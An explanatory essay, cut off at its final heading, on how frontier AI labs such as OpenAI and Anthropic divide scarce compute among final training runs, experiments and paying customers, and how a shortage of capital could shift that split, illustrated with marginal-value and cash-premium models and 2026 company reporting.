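# How AI labs divide scarce compute among training runs, paying customers and research experiments

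## The uses of a lab's compute and what tighter capital changes

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops AI models that are among the most capable in existence. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and Meta each have a lab within a much larger business. All these labs need very large numbers of specialised chips to create models and run them for users. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), an article about the document Anthropic published ahead of selling shares to the public.

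A chip that is training a new model cannot serve customers at the same time, so every lab has to divide its chips among competing uses. This division affects how fast AI improves, because the chips used for research this year shape next year's models. Labs might divide their chips quite differently if they found it harder to raise money. The leading labs have had plenty of capital so far, so most of the evidence about what they would do without it is indirect.

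### The fleet

A lab's fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, whether it owns, leases or rents them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. They rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get only part of the fleets their parent companies own.

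OpenAI has disclosed that its fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It can rent more at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit. In any given month, a lab's managers can therefore change how they divide the fleet much more easily than they can change its size.

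### What the chips do, and when it pays

Serving means running trained models, which engineers call inference, for users outside the lab. Paid serving brings in money immediately, from subscribers or from businesses that pay by the amount of text they process. Free serving brings in little or nothing directly, and labs offer it largely in the hope that some users will pay later. Anthropic includes paid serving in its cost of revenue but not free access.

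Everything else is research compute, and it covers several quite different activities.

The most visible use of a lab's compute is the final training run, which produces a released model. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Epoch AI estimates that the run behind GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, lasted between 90 and 165 days. The lab earns nothing from a model until its release, so it may wait half a year or more after committing the chips to see any revenue from it. Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, though Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

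Experiments are smaller or exploratory runs that test ideas or prepare for a final run, and runs whose models the lab never releases. Engineers sometimes call the preparatory ones "derisking runs". An experiment earns money only if its result is used in a later model that customers want. That might take a year, and many experiments never earn anything, though they may steer the lab away from a bad idea. Experiments also make up a large share of costs. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most research spending at the three companies they studied went to something other than final runs.

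Labs also use existing models to write training material, called synthetic data, for new ones. This work earns a return when the training run that uses the data does.

Finally, staff use the lab's own models, above all to write code and speed up research. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in an interview that if the company barred employees from using its models, it could earn billions of dollars in revenue by serving customers with the freed compute (Sozai's transcript, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). Some of the benefit of internal use comes within weeks, as engineers finish work sooner, and some comes much later, through better models.

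Some of these uses overlap. Rao described reinforcement learning as "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function", meaning that the chips spend most of their time running the model on practice tasks. An improvement that makes serving more efficient therefore does the same for part of research. Forecasters also group the uses in different ways. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, counts research automation and research experiments together as "internal deployment".

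### Three measures of compute

The research share is the fraction of a lab's total compute that goes to research, or of its compute spending where only dollar figures are known. Its value depends on what one counts.

Dollar figures are the easiest to find, because they appear in company accounts and press reports, but they depend on prices and bookkeeping. A unit of computing costs more on short-term rental than under a long contract. Accountants may also spread a cost over several years. Press reports put OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at $1 billion, amortised over "multiple years", while Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion.

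The second measure is hardware capacity. Analysts convert other AI chips into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's widely used H100, by comparing how many simple calculations each chip can theoretically perform per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second as the baseline. This puts chips from different makers on one scale, but it compares peak speeds, and real performance varies.

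The third measure, operations performed, counts the calculations the chips actually carried out. Denain and Wu link it to dollars with a formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning. Experiments tend to have low utilisation because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and machines sit idle between runs.

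An example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on research compute, including $20 million on a final run. The final run uses chips that cost $2 per H100-equivalent hour, at 30 per cent utilisation. The rest of the research uses chips that cost $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, at 10 per cent utilisation.

| | Dollars | H100-equivalent hours | Operations, as hours at full speed |
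|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $20 million | 10 million | 3 million |
| Other research | $80 million | 50 million | 5 million |
| Final run's share | 20% | 17% | 38% |

All three percentages are correct. The dollar share is the right one for questions about budgets, and the operations share comes closer to measuring how much computation went into the model itself.

Comparisons between real labs show the same kind of gap between spending and capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. At the end of that year it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity, according to an estimate OpenAI gave its investors, and about 68 per cent as many H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's median figures. Epoch AI offers several possible reasons without settling on one, including that Anthropic's fleet may have grown mostly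 late in the year and that Anthropic relies more on cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google.

Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and estimates of the labs' compute depend on whether those chips are counted. Anthropic pays for that computing and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the machines. Epoch AI reckons that the choice may change its estimates of the two labs' compute by 10 to 25 per cent. All of these chips serve customers, so including them lowers the research share. The lab may also be unable to switch them to research, which is a fair reason for leaving them out.

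### The value of one more unit

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses them only for serving customers and research. The marginal value of compute in each use is what one more unit would be worth there. It normally falls as units are added, because a sensible lab serves its best-paying customers and runs its most promising experiments first. In this example, one more unit is worth 10 − 0.1*s* in serving, where *s* is the number of units already serving customers, and 12 − 0.1*r* in research, where *r* is the number already doing research. These values are in millions of dollars, with future earnings discounted for delay and risk.

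If the lab splits the fleet evenly, the next unit is worth 5 in serving and 7 in research, so moving one unit from customers to research gains the lab about 2. The gain shrinks with each move and reaches zero at 40 units of serving and 60 of research, where one more unit is worth 6 in either use. Any further move loses money. With any number of uses, a lab gains by moving a unit whenever the unit is worth more elsewhere, so a good division makes the marginal values equal.

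Average values can mislead a lab about where to put its next unit of compute. At the best split in this example, the average unit is worth 8 in serving and 9 in research, but the lab still has no reason to move any compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. That average does not by itself show that the next chip should go to customers.

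If the fleet shrinks to 80 units, the best split becomes 30 for serving and 50 for research, and the marginal value rises to 7 in both uses. Each use loses ten units, but research's share rises slightly, from 60 to 62.5 per cent. With differently shaped curves it could have fallen, so knowing that a lab has fewer chips isn't enough to predict which use will lose share.

In practice, nobody can observe the research curve. A lab can see what customers pay this week, but it has to guess the value of an experiment because the products that might result do not exist yet. Rao's account of how Anthropic handles this is one of the more detailed public ones. He said each team sets out what it would do with more compute, managers discuss the likely returns, and they can change the allocation on fairly short notice. He also said Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even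 when that makes customers harder to serve. Rao is an executive describing his own company and gives no figures, but his account suggests something like the marginal rule with a fixed minimum for model development.

Compute is also not always fungible, meaning easy for a lab to shift between uses. Rao said that Anthropic uses three families of chips fungibly and that reaching this point took years of investment. Tom's Hardware reported on an analysis of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built with several generations of chips. Training works best when every chip finishes each step at about the same time, which is harder with mixed generations, so xAI moved its core training to a newer site. Anthropic now rents the older one.

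### Short of chips or short of money

A lab in a compute shortage has the money but cannot get enough chips or power in time. A lab in a capital shortage cannot raise or borrow enough to pay for the compute it wants, even if it is available. The leading labs have been short of compute in 2026. Anthropic told prospective investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30 per cent during the year. Anthropic was not short of money. At the end of June it had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The way a lab rations chips in a compute shortage is only partial evidence of how it would ration them in a capital shortage, because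 it would then also have to consider which uses help pay next month's bills.

Tighter capital could affect a lab in several ways, and more expensive debt is the one already visible. Investors have been selling AI-related bonds since October 2026. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, measured the effect on spreads, the extra interest that borrowers pay above a safe benchmark. Over three months, the median spread rose by 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects but only 0.18 points for the big cloud companies. Yields on the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents computing to AI labs, reached about 17.5 per cent, and CoreWeave said it planned to avoid more borrowing of that kind through 2027.

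Tighter capital affects the labs indirectly, through higher rents or data centres that never get built. The effect would also take time. Investors quoted in CNA's *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress*, a Reuters report from November, expected little change to spending in 2027 because many projects were already under way, though they were thinking mainly of new regulation.

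A failed funding round would affect a lab faster. A lab that spends more than it earns depends on new investment to cover the difference, and if investors decline or offer much less than it asked for, it has to cut spending within months.

Investors might also keep their money in but demand profit. This pressure could grow once a lab sells shares to the public, as Anthropic is preparing to do. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future compute and needs its revenue to grow to match. Its reported revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. That growth is very fast by ordinary standards but slower than in the previous quarter. If it slowed much further, shareholders could reasonably object to using so many chips for work that might not earn money for a year, or ever.

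There are three views of how a lab would divide its 100 units if capital became tight. One is that it would put paying customers first, because serving them brings in cash that it can no longer raise elsewhere. Another is that it would protect research, because a lab whose models fall behind will soon lose its customers and investors. The third is that it would keep the two roughly in balance. This view draws on Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which argues that labs should spend comparable amounts on training models and on running them, provided they can trade one off against the other without making the models worse.

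## The view that paying customers would come first

One argument for putting customers first is that serving them brings in money immediately, while research brings it in later, if at all. A lab that cannot raise money therefore has to cover its rent, salaries and interest from customer revenue.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said no lab spends all its compute on training because a lab without revenue could not raise money, sign compute deals or buy more compute for the following year. So even a lab that cares only about research has a reason to serve customers, and that reason is stronger when investors are harder to persuade.

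Serving customers also looks very profitable. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and Tom's Hardware estimates that partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents. Anthropic had more demand than it could meet, so it could probably have sold the capacity of an extra chip.

A lab also cannot easily shrink its compute bill. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Leaving the chips idle therefore saves little, but moving them from research to customers can bring in cash. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

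Amodei's interview also gives a reason to think that a modest cut to research would do limited damage. He described a simplified lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for training. Serving customers brings in $150 billion, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. He said this lab might not want to raise research to 70 per cent of its compute because returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same improvement however much the lab already uses. The lab would have 1.4 times as much research compute, but the extra $20 billion would buy only a slightly better model.

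The same reasoning applies to cuts in research compute. If Amodei's lab moved $10 billion of compute from research to serving customers, its research compute would fall by a fifth. If returns to research compute are logarithmic, the lab would lose about a third of the gain from one doubling. If there were enough demand at current prices, revenue would rise by $30 billion. A lab that needed cash quickly would find that hard to turn down.

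### How a cash premium changes the split

A small model puts these considerations together. It is the author's illustration and does not describe how any particular lab makes decisions.

Let *x* be the share of the fleet used for research, so that 1 − *x* serves customers. Both uses have logarithmic returns. The weight *r* measures how much the lab values current revenue, and *v* measures how much it values the results of research. Because the benefits of research come later, the lab multiplies *v* by a discount *d*, a number between 0 and 1.

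The last term, *m*, is the cash premium, which is the extra worth of a dollar earned now to a lab that cannot easily raise money. With a premium of 0, a dollar is worth one dollar to the lab, and with a premium of 1 it is worth two. The premium would be 1 if the lab could sell new shares only at half of what its owners thought they were worth, because each dollar raised would cost the owners two dollars' worth of the company.

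The lab chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

(1 + m)·r·ln(1 − x) + d·v·ln(x)

At the best split, one more unit of compute is worth the same in either use:

d·v / x = (1 + m)·r / (1 − x)

Rearranging gives the research share:

research share = d·v / (d·v + (1 + m)·r)

If d·v equals r and there is no cash premium, research gets half the fleet. A cash premium of 1 cuts research's share to one third, so a lab with 100 units would move about 17 of them from research to customers.

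More expensive capital affects both *d* and *m* in this formula. When investors demand a higher return, the lab discounts distant earnings more heavily, so *d* falls. When the lab struggles to raise money at all, *m* rises. Suppose that research pays off after two years, and that the split is even when the lab discounts at 15 per cent a year and has no cash premium. The research share then varies as follows.

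| Discount rate per year | No cash premium | Cash premium of 0.5 | Cash premium of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 44% | 34% | 28% |

Doubling the discount rate lowers research's share of compute by about 6 percentage points. A cash premium of 1 lowers it by about 17, and the two together lower it by 22. By these estimates, a lab that can still raise money at a high price would change its split much less than a lab that can hardly raise money at all.

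With logarithmic returns in both uses, the size of the fleet doesn't affect the split between research and customers. A lab that loses a fifth of its chips cuts each use by a fifth. Customers gain share only because cash has become more valuable.

The model is also a better guide to the direction of change than to where a lab would end up. Research and internal use took at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so its cash premium was probably close to zero. If it had also split its compute well, then d·v was about twice r. A cash premium of 1 would then lower research's share from two-thirds to one half, giving customers much more compute than before but no more than research.

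These results depend heavily on several assumptions, including how long the shortage lasts. The formula gives a premium to today's dollars but not to the dollars that research will earn later. If the lab expects money to be just as scarce in two years, those later dollars deserve the same premium, so the premiums cancel and the even split returns. The cash premium therefore matters most when the lab expects the shortage to end before the research earns money. In a longer shortage, most of the pressure to cut research would have to come from the discount rate.

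The size of the shift from research to serving also depends on how quickly the returns to serving diminish. With logarithmic returns, each additional customer is worth less than the one before. If a lab has a long queue of customers who would all pay the same price, the value of each additional customer falls more slowly, and the shift is larger. In the extreme case where every extra unit of serving earns the same amount, a cash premium of 1 cuts research's share of compute from one half to one quarter.

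The assumption most likely to fail is that demand holds up. In Amodei's account, a lab buys its compute in advance with a target split in mind, but demand then determines the actual split. If customers want more than expected, serving grows, research gets less compute and the lab is more profitable. If they want less, the lab has spare chips for research but loses money. Weak demand might well make investors pull back too. In the formula, *r* would then fall as *m* rose. If *r* halved while the cash premium went from 0 to 1, the research share would not change.

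So the view is most convincing for a lab that runs short of money while customers are still waiting.

### Whether customers would be waiting

In April 2026, OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes from it. OpenAI claimed to be adding capacity much faster than Anthropic and wrote, "That gap matters because compute is now a product constraint." It argued that a lab with too little compute would eventually be unable to improve its products and serve its customers. OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027, and it planned to reach 30 itself by 2030.

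Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was making "some very tough trades" over things it was not pursuing for lack of compute, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Traffic through the service that businesses use to reach OpenAI's models had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that language models read and write.

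The memo was a sales pitch, and OpenAI had an interest in making its data-centre spending look wise and Anthropic's caution look foolish. Even so, the evidence of unmet demand is fairly good, which supports an important part of the customers-first view. If a lab in OpenAI's position had run short of money, it could have moved chips from research to customers and expected to sell the capacity.

But OpenAI had plenty of money when it wrote the memo, with a $122 billion fundraise helping to pay for its expansion (Quartz, 2026). It responded to the shortage by getting more chips, which a lab short of capital could not do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading labs together probably used less than half. That left a lot of compute for a rich lab to bid for. OpenAI also did not suggest that research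 should make way for customers. In a passage of the memo quoted by Quartz, OpenAI wrote that new infrastructure "lets us train more capable models".

Evidence from outside the labs also suggests that demand has been outgrowing supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, calculates how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. It assumes that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, were serving one large openly available model, Kimi K2.6.

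A model answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input at once, which takes time that depends mostly on how fast the chips can calculate. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chips can move data out of memory. For each stage, Emberson and Sevilla took the longer of the calculating time and the data-moving time. They then accounted for two common techniques. In one, chips that are waiting for memory start reading the next batch of requests. In the other, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them.

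Real systems fall well short of this ideal, so Emberson and Sevilla fitted their calculation to 111 measured runs of a closely related model. The fit implied that chips reach about 65 per cent of their peak calculating speed and only 30 per cent of their peak memory speed. This lowered the estimate for a rack of 72 GB200 chips from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

The world total depends heavily on the length of the input. Emberson and Sevilla estimated it for inputs of 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 tokens per 1,000 tokens of output. The chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second with the shortest inputs, 6 billion with the middle length and 500 million with the longest, which is typical of AI agents working on a large software project. Emberson and Sevilla expected this capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year.

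Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens that Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, and so has an outside estimate of the total for all providers. Emberson and Sevilla also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or staff at Meta reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand with short inputs, but might not come close with the longest ones. The forecast of a "compute crunch" therefore depends mainly on demand growing faster than supply, and on users moving towards longer tasks.

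Newer supply figures narrow the gap, but a supply that grows 4.6-fold still falls behind a demand that grows tenfold, if the demand figure is right. The 4.6-fold figure comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which uses a different measure, based on the kind of work that AI agents do. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), this growth covers the year to the second quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to slow, partly because the move to Nvidia's latest generation of chips brought an unusually large gain.

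The demand figure counts tokens rather than revenue, which is a serious weakness when a lab needs cash. Many of Google's tokens go into summaries on its search pages, which users do not pay for. Some of the other demand comes from free users and from subscribers on flat monthly fees. A lab short of capital would probably raise prices and offer less for free, and some of this demand would disappear.

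The supply estimate also assumes that every GB200 and GB300 chip serves users and none is used for training or research. If labs and other companies used half of those chips for research, serving capacity would be half as large. Emberson and Sevilla left out all other chips, which lowers the estimate.

A crunch would at least make a lab's chips more valuable. Hindustan Times reported in the spring of 2026 that renting one of Nvidia's most advanced chips for an hour cost $4.08, up 48 per cent in two months. A lab that needed cash and had too few customers might be able to rent chips to another company, as xAI has done with Colossus 1, though that would also take compute away from research. Renting would be much less effective if all the labs ran short of money together, because the companies most likely to rent the chips would be cutting back too.

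### OpenAI's shift towards ChatGPT

Unmet demand shows that a lab could earn cash by moving chips to customers, but not that it would do so. The closest thing to a test is a February 2026 Financial Times investigation, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. It drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, who said that OpenAI had moved resources away from experimental work and towards the language models behind ChatGPT, its main product.

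OpenAI's researchers must apply to senior executives for computing "credits" before starting a project. According to people close to the company, those who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too little compute to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora, which makes video, and DALL-E, which makes images, felt neglected. In December 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests and Anthropic had made progress in coding.

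Several senior people left OpenAI. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with his approach and thought the existing kind of language model was more promising. The newspaper named two other departures that had less to do with compute. Andrea Vallone had worked on protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT, and two people familiar with her exit said the task had been "impossible". Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

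Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this view. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that extend beyond any single product.

Both accounts could be true. Training the next language model and running experiments to prepare for it count as research compute, even when the purpose is to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore refuse credits to a researcher who worked on something else and give the chips to a language-model team without changing the share of compute that goes to research. Chen gave no figures, and he may count more work as long-term research than the people who left do. The employees said which projects got compute but not how much went to customers. They mainly described a change in the kinds of research OpenAI favoured. This is some evidence that OpenAI came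 to prefer work with quicker results, but only weak evidence that it moved compute from research to customers.

Competition seems to have been the main cause. Reuters reported in *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation faces investor scrutiny amid strategy shift, FT reports* (2026) that OpenAI redrew its product plans twice in six months, first in response to Google and then in response to Anthropic. It raised $122 billion during the same period. Money may still have played some part. The Financial Times noted that OpenAI had to show investors it could earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation.

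OpenAI also closed its Sora app in March 2026, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Sora had its own users, so OpenAI was choosing some customers over others. This fits the idea that a lab under pressure gives chips to whoever pays best, but it does not show that research would lose chips next.

Some investors might welcome a lasting shift towards customers. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's advantage now lies in the habits of its hundreds of millions of users, and that whether it has the best model is the wrong question. If she is right, a lab could let its research slip for a while without losing many customers. In the model, that means a lower *v* and a smaller research share, even before money gets tight.

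The events of that spring count against her, at least for business customers. Quartz reported that OpenAI's share of American companies' spending on AI had fallen from 50 to 27 per cent, while Anthropic's had risen to 40. Later in April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets after losing ground to Anthropic, and that some people inside the company worried about how it would pay for its infrastructure. This is the closest OpenAI came to a shortage of money in these reports. If business customers left because they preferred Anthropic's models, using more chips to serve customers would not have brought many back.

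## The view that research would be protected

The main reason to think that a lab short of money would protect its research is the risk of losing customers to a lab with a better model. Labs sell access to models that go out of date quickly, so next year's revenue depends on the research they do now. OpenAI, for example, lost business customers to Anthropic, and a better model might have won them back.

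### Next year's revenue

Many of a lab's customers can leave at any time. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic warned future shareholders that many of its large clients had no long-term contracts. Two customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

A rough example with invented numbers shows what a cut to research might cost. Suppose a lab earns $1 billion a month and moves some chips from research to customers for six months, which brings in an extra $200 million a month, or $1.2 billion in all. The cut delays its next model by three months. During the delay customers drift to rivals and the lab loses a tenth of its remaining revenue each month, so it earns about $2.4 billion. If the new model had arrived on time and raised revenue to $1.5 billion a month, the lab would have earned $4.5 billion over those three months. The delay therefore costs the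 lab about $2.1 billion, roughly $900 million more than it gained by moving the chips.

The cut would make sense only if the lab valued a dollar now at more than about $1.70 of later revenue, a cash premium of about 0.7. But if the delay were one month instead of three, the lab would lose only $600 million, and the cut would pay even with no cash premium. So the argument depends heavily on how long a research cut delays the lab.

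Nobody outside the labs has a good estimate of how much cutting research compute would delay a lab. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates that a lab that halved research's share of compute throughout an 18-month stretch of rapid progress would finish about four months late. That figure assumes that the lab's fleet of chips doubles every six months. If the fleet did not grow, the delay would be 7.5 months, which is the more relevant number for a lab that cannot afford new chips. Both figures rest on Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of research compute.

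The slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 offers a partial test of how quickly an ageing model loses customers. Mowshowitz attributes much of it to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, one of its main models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. He also mentions problems with data retention and claims that usage dips in the summer. If he is right about quality, falling behind slowed Anthropic's growth within months. But its revenue rose by 45 per cent in the quarter, so the example above, in which revenue shrinks by a tenth each month, may be too pessimistic for a short lapse.

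### Investors and rivals

The prices investors have paid for the labs make sense only if revenue grows far beyond its current level. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) estimates that the labs' combined annual revenue would have to reach $2.79 trillion by the tenth year to justify those prices, or $733 billion with a lower discount rate and higher profit margins. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Labs would probably need much better models to close that gap, so cutting research to please investors might undermine the reason they invested.

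But those investors may want cash sooner when capital is tight. A company valued mostly for the profits it might earn in the 2030s would then lose more of its value than a company that earns good profits today.

Timing gives labs another reason to favour research. A lab's supply of chips for this year is largely settled, but it can still influence the next big funding decision, when investors will judge its technology. If that decision is a year or two away, the lab should use more of its chips for research and worry less about improving its current products. But a lab that has to raise money within a few months must impress investors with what it already has, and a lab in a capital shortage may well be in that position.

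Labs tend to promise investors both research and capacity to serve customers. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, the uses it listed included safety research and more compute to meet growing demand.

Competition also discourages labs from cutting research. Dario Amodei has called for AI companies to release new capabilities more slowly, but Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share-sale document that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. If Anthropic will not slow down alone for safety, it would presumably be reluctant to do so to save money.

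This reason is strongest when only one lab is short of money. If capital became scarce for everyone, several labs would slow down together and each would lose fewer customers to the others. But Google and Meta can fund research from their other businesses, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not count on all their rivals slowing down too.

### Research that speeds up research

Labs hope their models will do more and more of the work of building new models. Mowshowitz describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan, which the company calls "closing the loop", and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails. According to Mint, Claude already wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

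If a lab succeeds in automating AI research, the compute it uses for research now will make all its later research faster. Ordinary sales to customers don't have this effect, so a lab that expects to succeed soon might refuse to move chips away from research even if customers offered a very high premium.

The code figures only weakly support this expectation. An engineer who produces 45 times as much code has not necessarily made 45 times as much progress, and Anthropic chose these numbers to impress potential investors. Also, if research compute were worth more than any sale, labs would not serve customers, except perhaps to learn from them. Labs do serve customers, largely because they have bills to pay and would gain nothing from the loop if they ran out of money before it closed. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, and Mint reports that about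 half of that is due through 2030.

### Anthropic's stated priority

In its share-sale document, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* of 26 October 2026, Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" with a strategy that prioritises frontier research. Gan quotes this passage.

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports unmet demand in the same document. It could presumably move some chips from research to customers, who would buy the extra capacity. Because it keeps those chips in research, Gan infers that it must value a unit of research compute above the revenue the unit would earn from customers. Gan notes that part of this value comes from staying ahead of rivals.

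Tom's Hardware estimated serving margins that imply Anthropic earned about $5.50 in revenue, after partner fees and marketing, for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If another dollar spent on serving would earn as much, Anthropic must think that a dollar of research compute is worth more than $5.50.

That number is an average, and the customers Anthropic cannot serve may be worth much less than its current ones, especially if they pay a flat monthly fee. Some chips may also be hard to switch to other uses, since Anthropic warns in the same document that it could end up with leased equipment poorly suited to its needs. Gan's inference is therefore better evidence that Anthropic values research above extra sales than of the size of the difference.

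The description of Anthropic as a research lab is even weaker evidence. A company writes a prospectus partly to sell its shares, and Anthropic's investors are mostly paying for future growth, so it has good reason to stress research. Investors could sue over a false claim about unmet demand, but a statement about priorities is hard to disprove. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute among training, research and serving.

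Microsoft visibly gave up revenue to keep chips for its own use. Its cloud business, Azure, rents computing to other companies. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (April 2026) reports that Azure grew more slowly than investors expected because Microsoft had kept those chips. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that new chips went first to Microsoft's own Copilot products and then to research and development, and that Azure's customers got the rest. If Azure had received all the chips that arrived in the previous two quarters, she said, its growth would have been above 40 percent.

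So Microsoft put research ahead of one group of paying customers but behind another. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a commercial reason rather than expressing a preference for research. He said the company's own products had higher margins and customers who were worth more over time. Microsoft was also in no danger of running out of money.

### How labs rationed customers in 2026

A lab that keeps chips for research during a shortage has to give some customers less than they want. R&D World reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and its peers were tightening usage limits and moving more agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, towards metered pricing, where customers pay for each token. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from Forrester, a consultancy that advises business customers, says that the new limits frustrated many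 of Anthropic's customers and that the company was still partly subsidising their use.

Usage limits are a cheap way to free chips. A flat-fee subscriber who runs an agent all night uses a lot of compute but brings in no extra revenue. If the lab limits that use, it loses revenue only when the subscriber cancels.

Labs can also restrict who gets a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, and gave access to only a limited number of companies. Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than almost any human, and that it wanted defenders to use it first. Stratechery took that concern seriously but suggested another possible motive. Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing models, and users were complaining that it had made Claude less capable. Releasing Mythos widely, especially to flat-fee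 subscribers, would have made the shortage much worse.

Both explanations could be right. According to Gan, Anthropic states in its registration statement that it has limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures can keep pace. A lab with plenty of chips might do the same, so a restricted release is poor evidence that a lab is protecting research.

OpenAI changed its price tiers in late September 2026, around the developer day where it introduced a tool called dots. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, read the change as a sign that OpenAI was short of compute, because always-on assistants are expensive to run.

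Anthropic placed limits on paying customers when demand exceeded its capacity, and their share of its compute fell. Gan calculates that they accounted for at most 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. Not all of the remainder counts as research, because part of it went to free users.

### Raising prices

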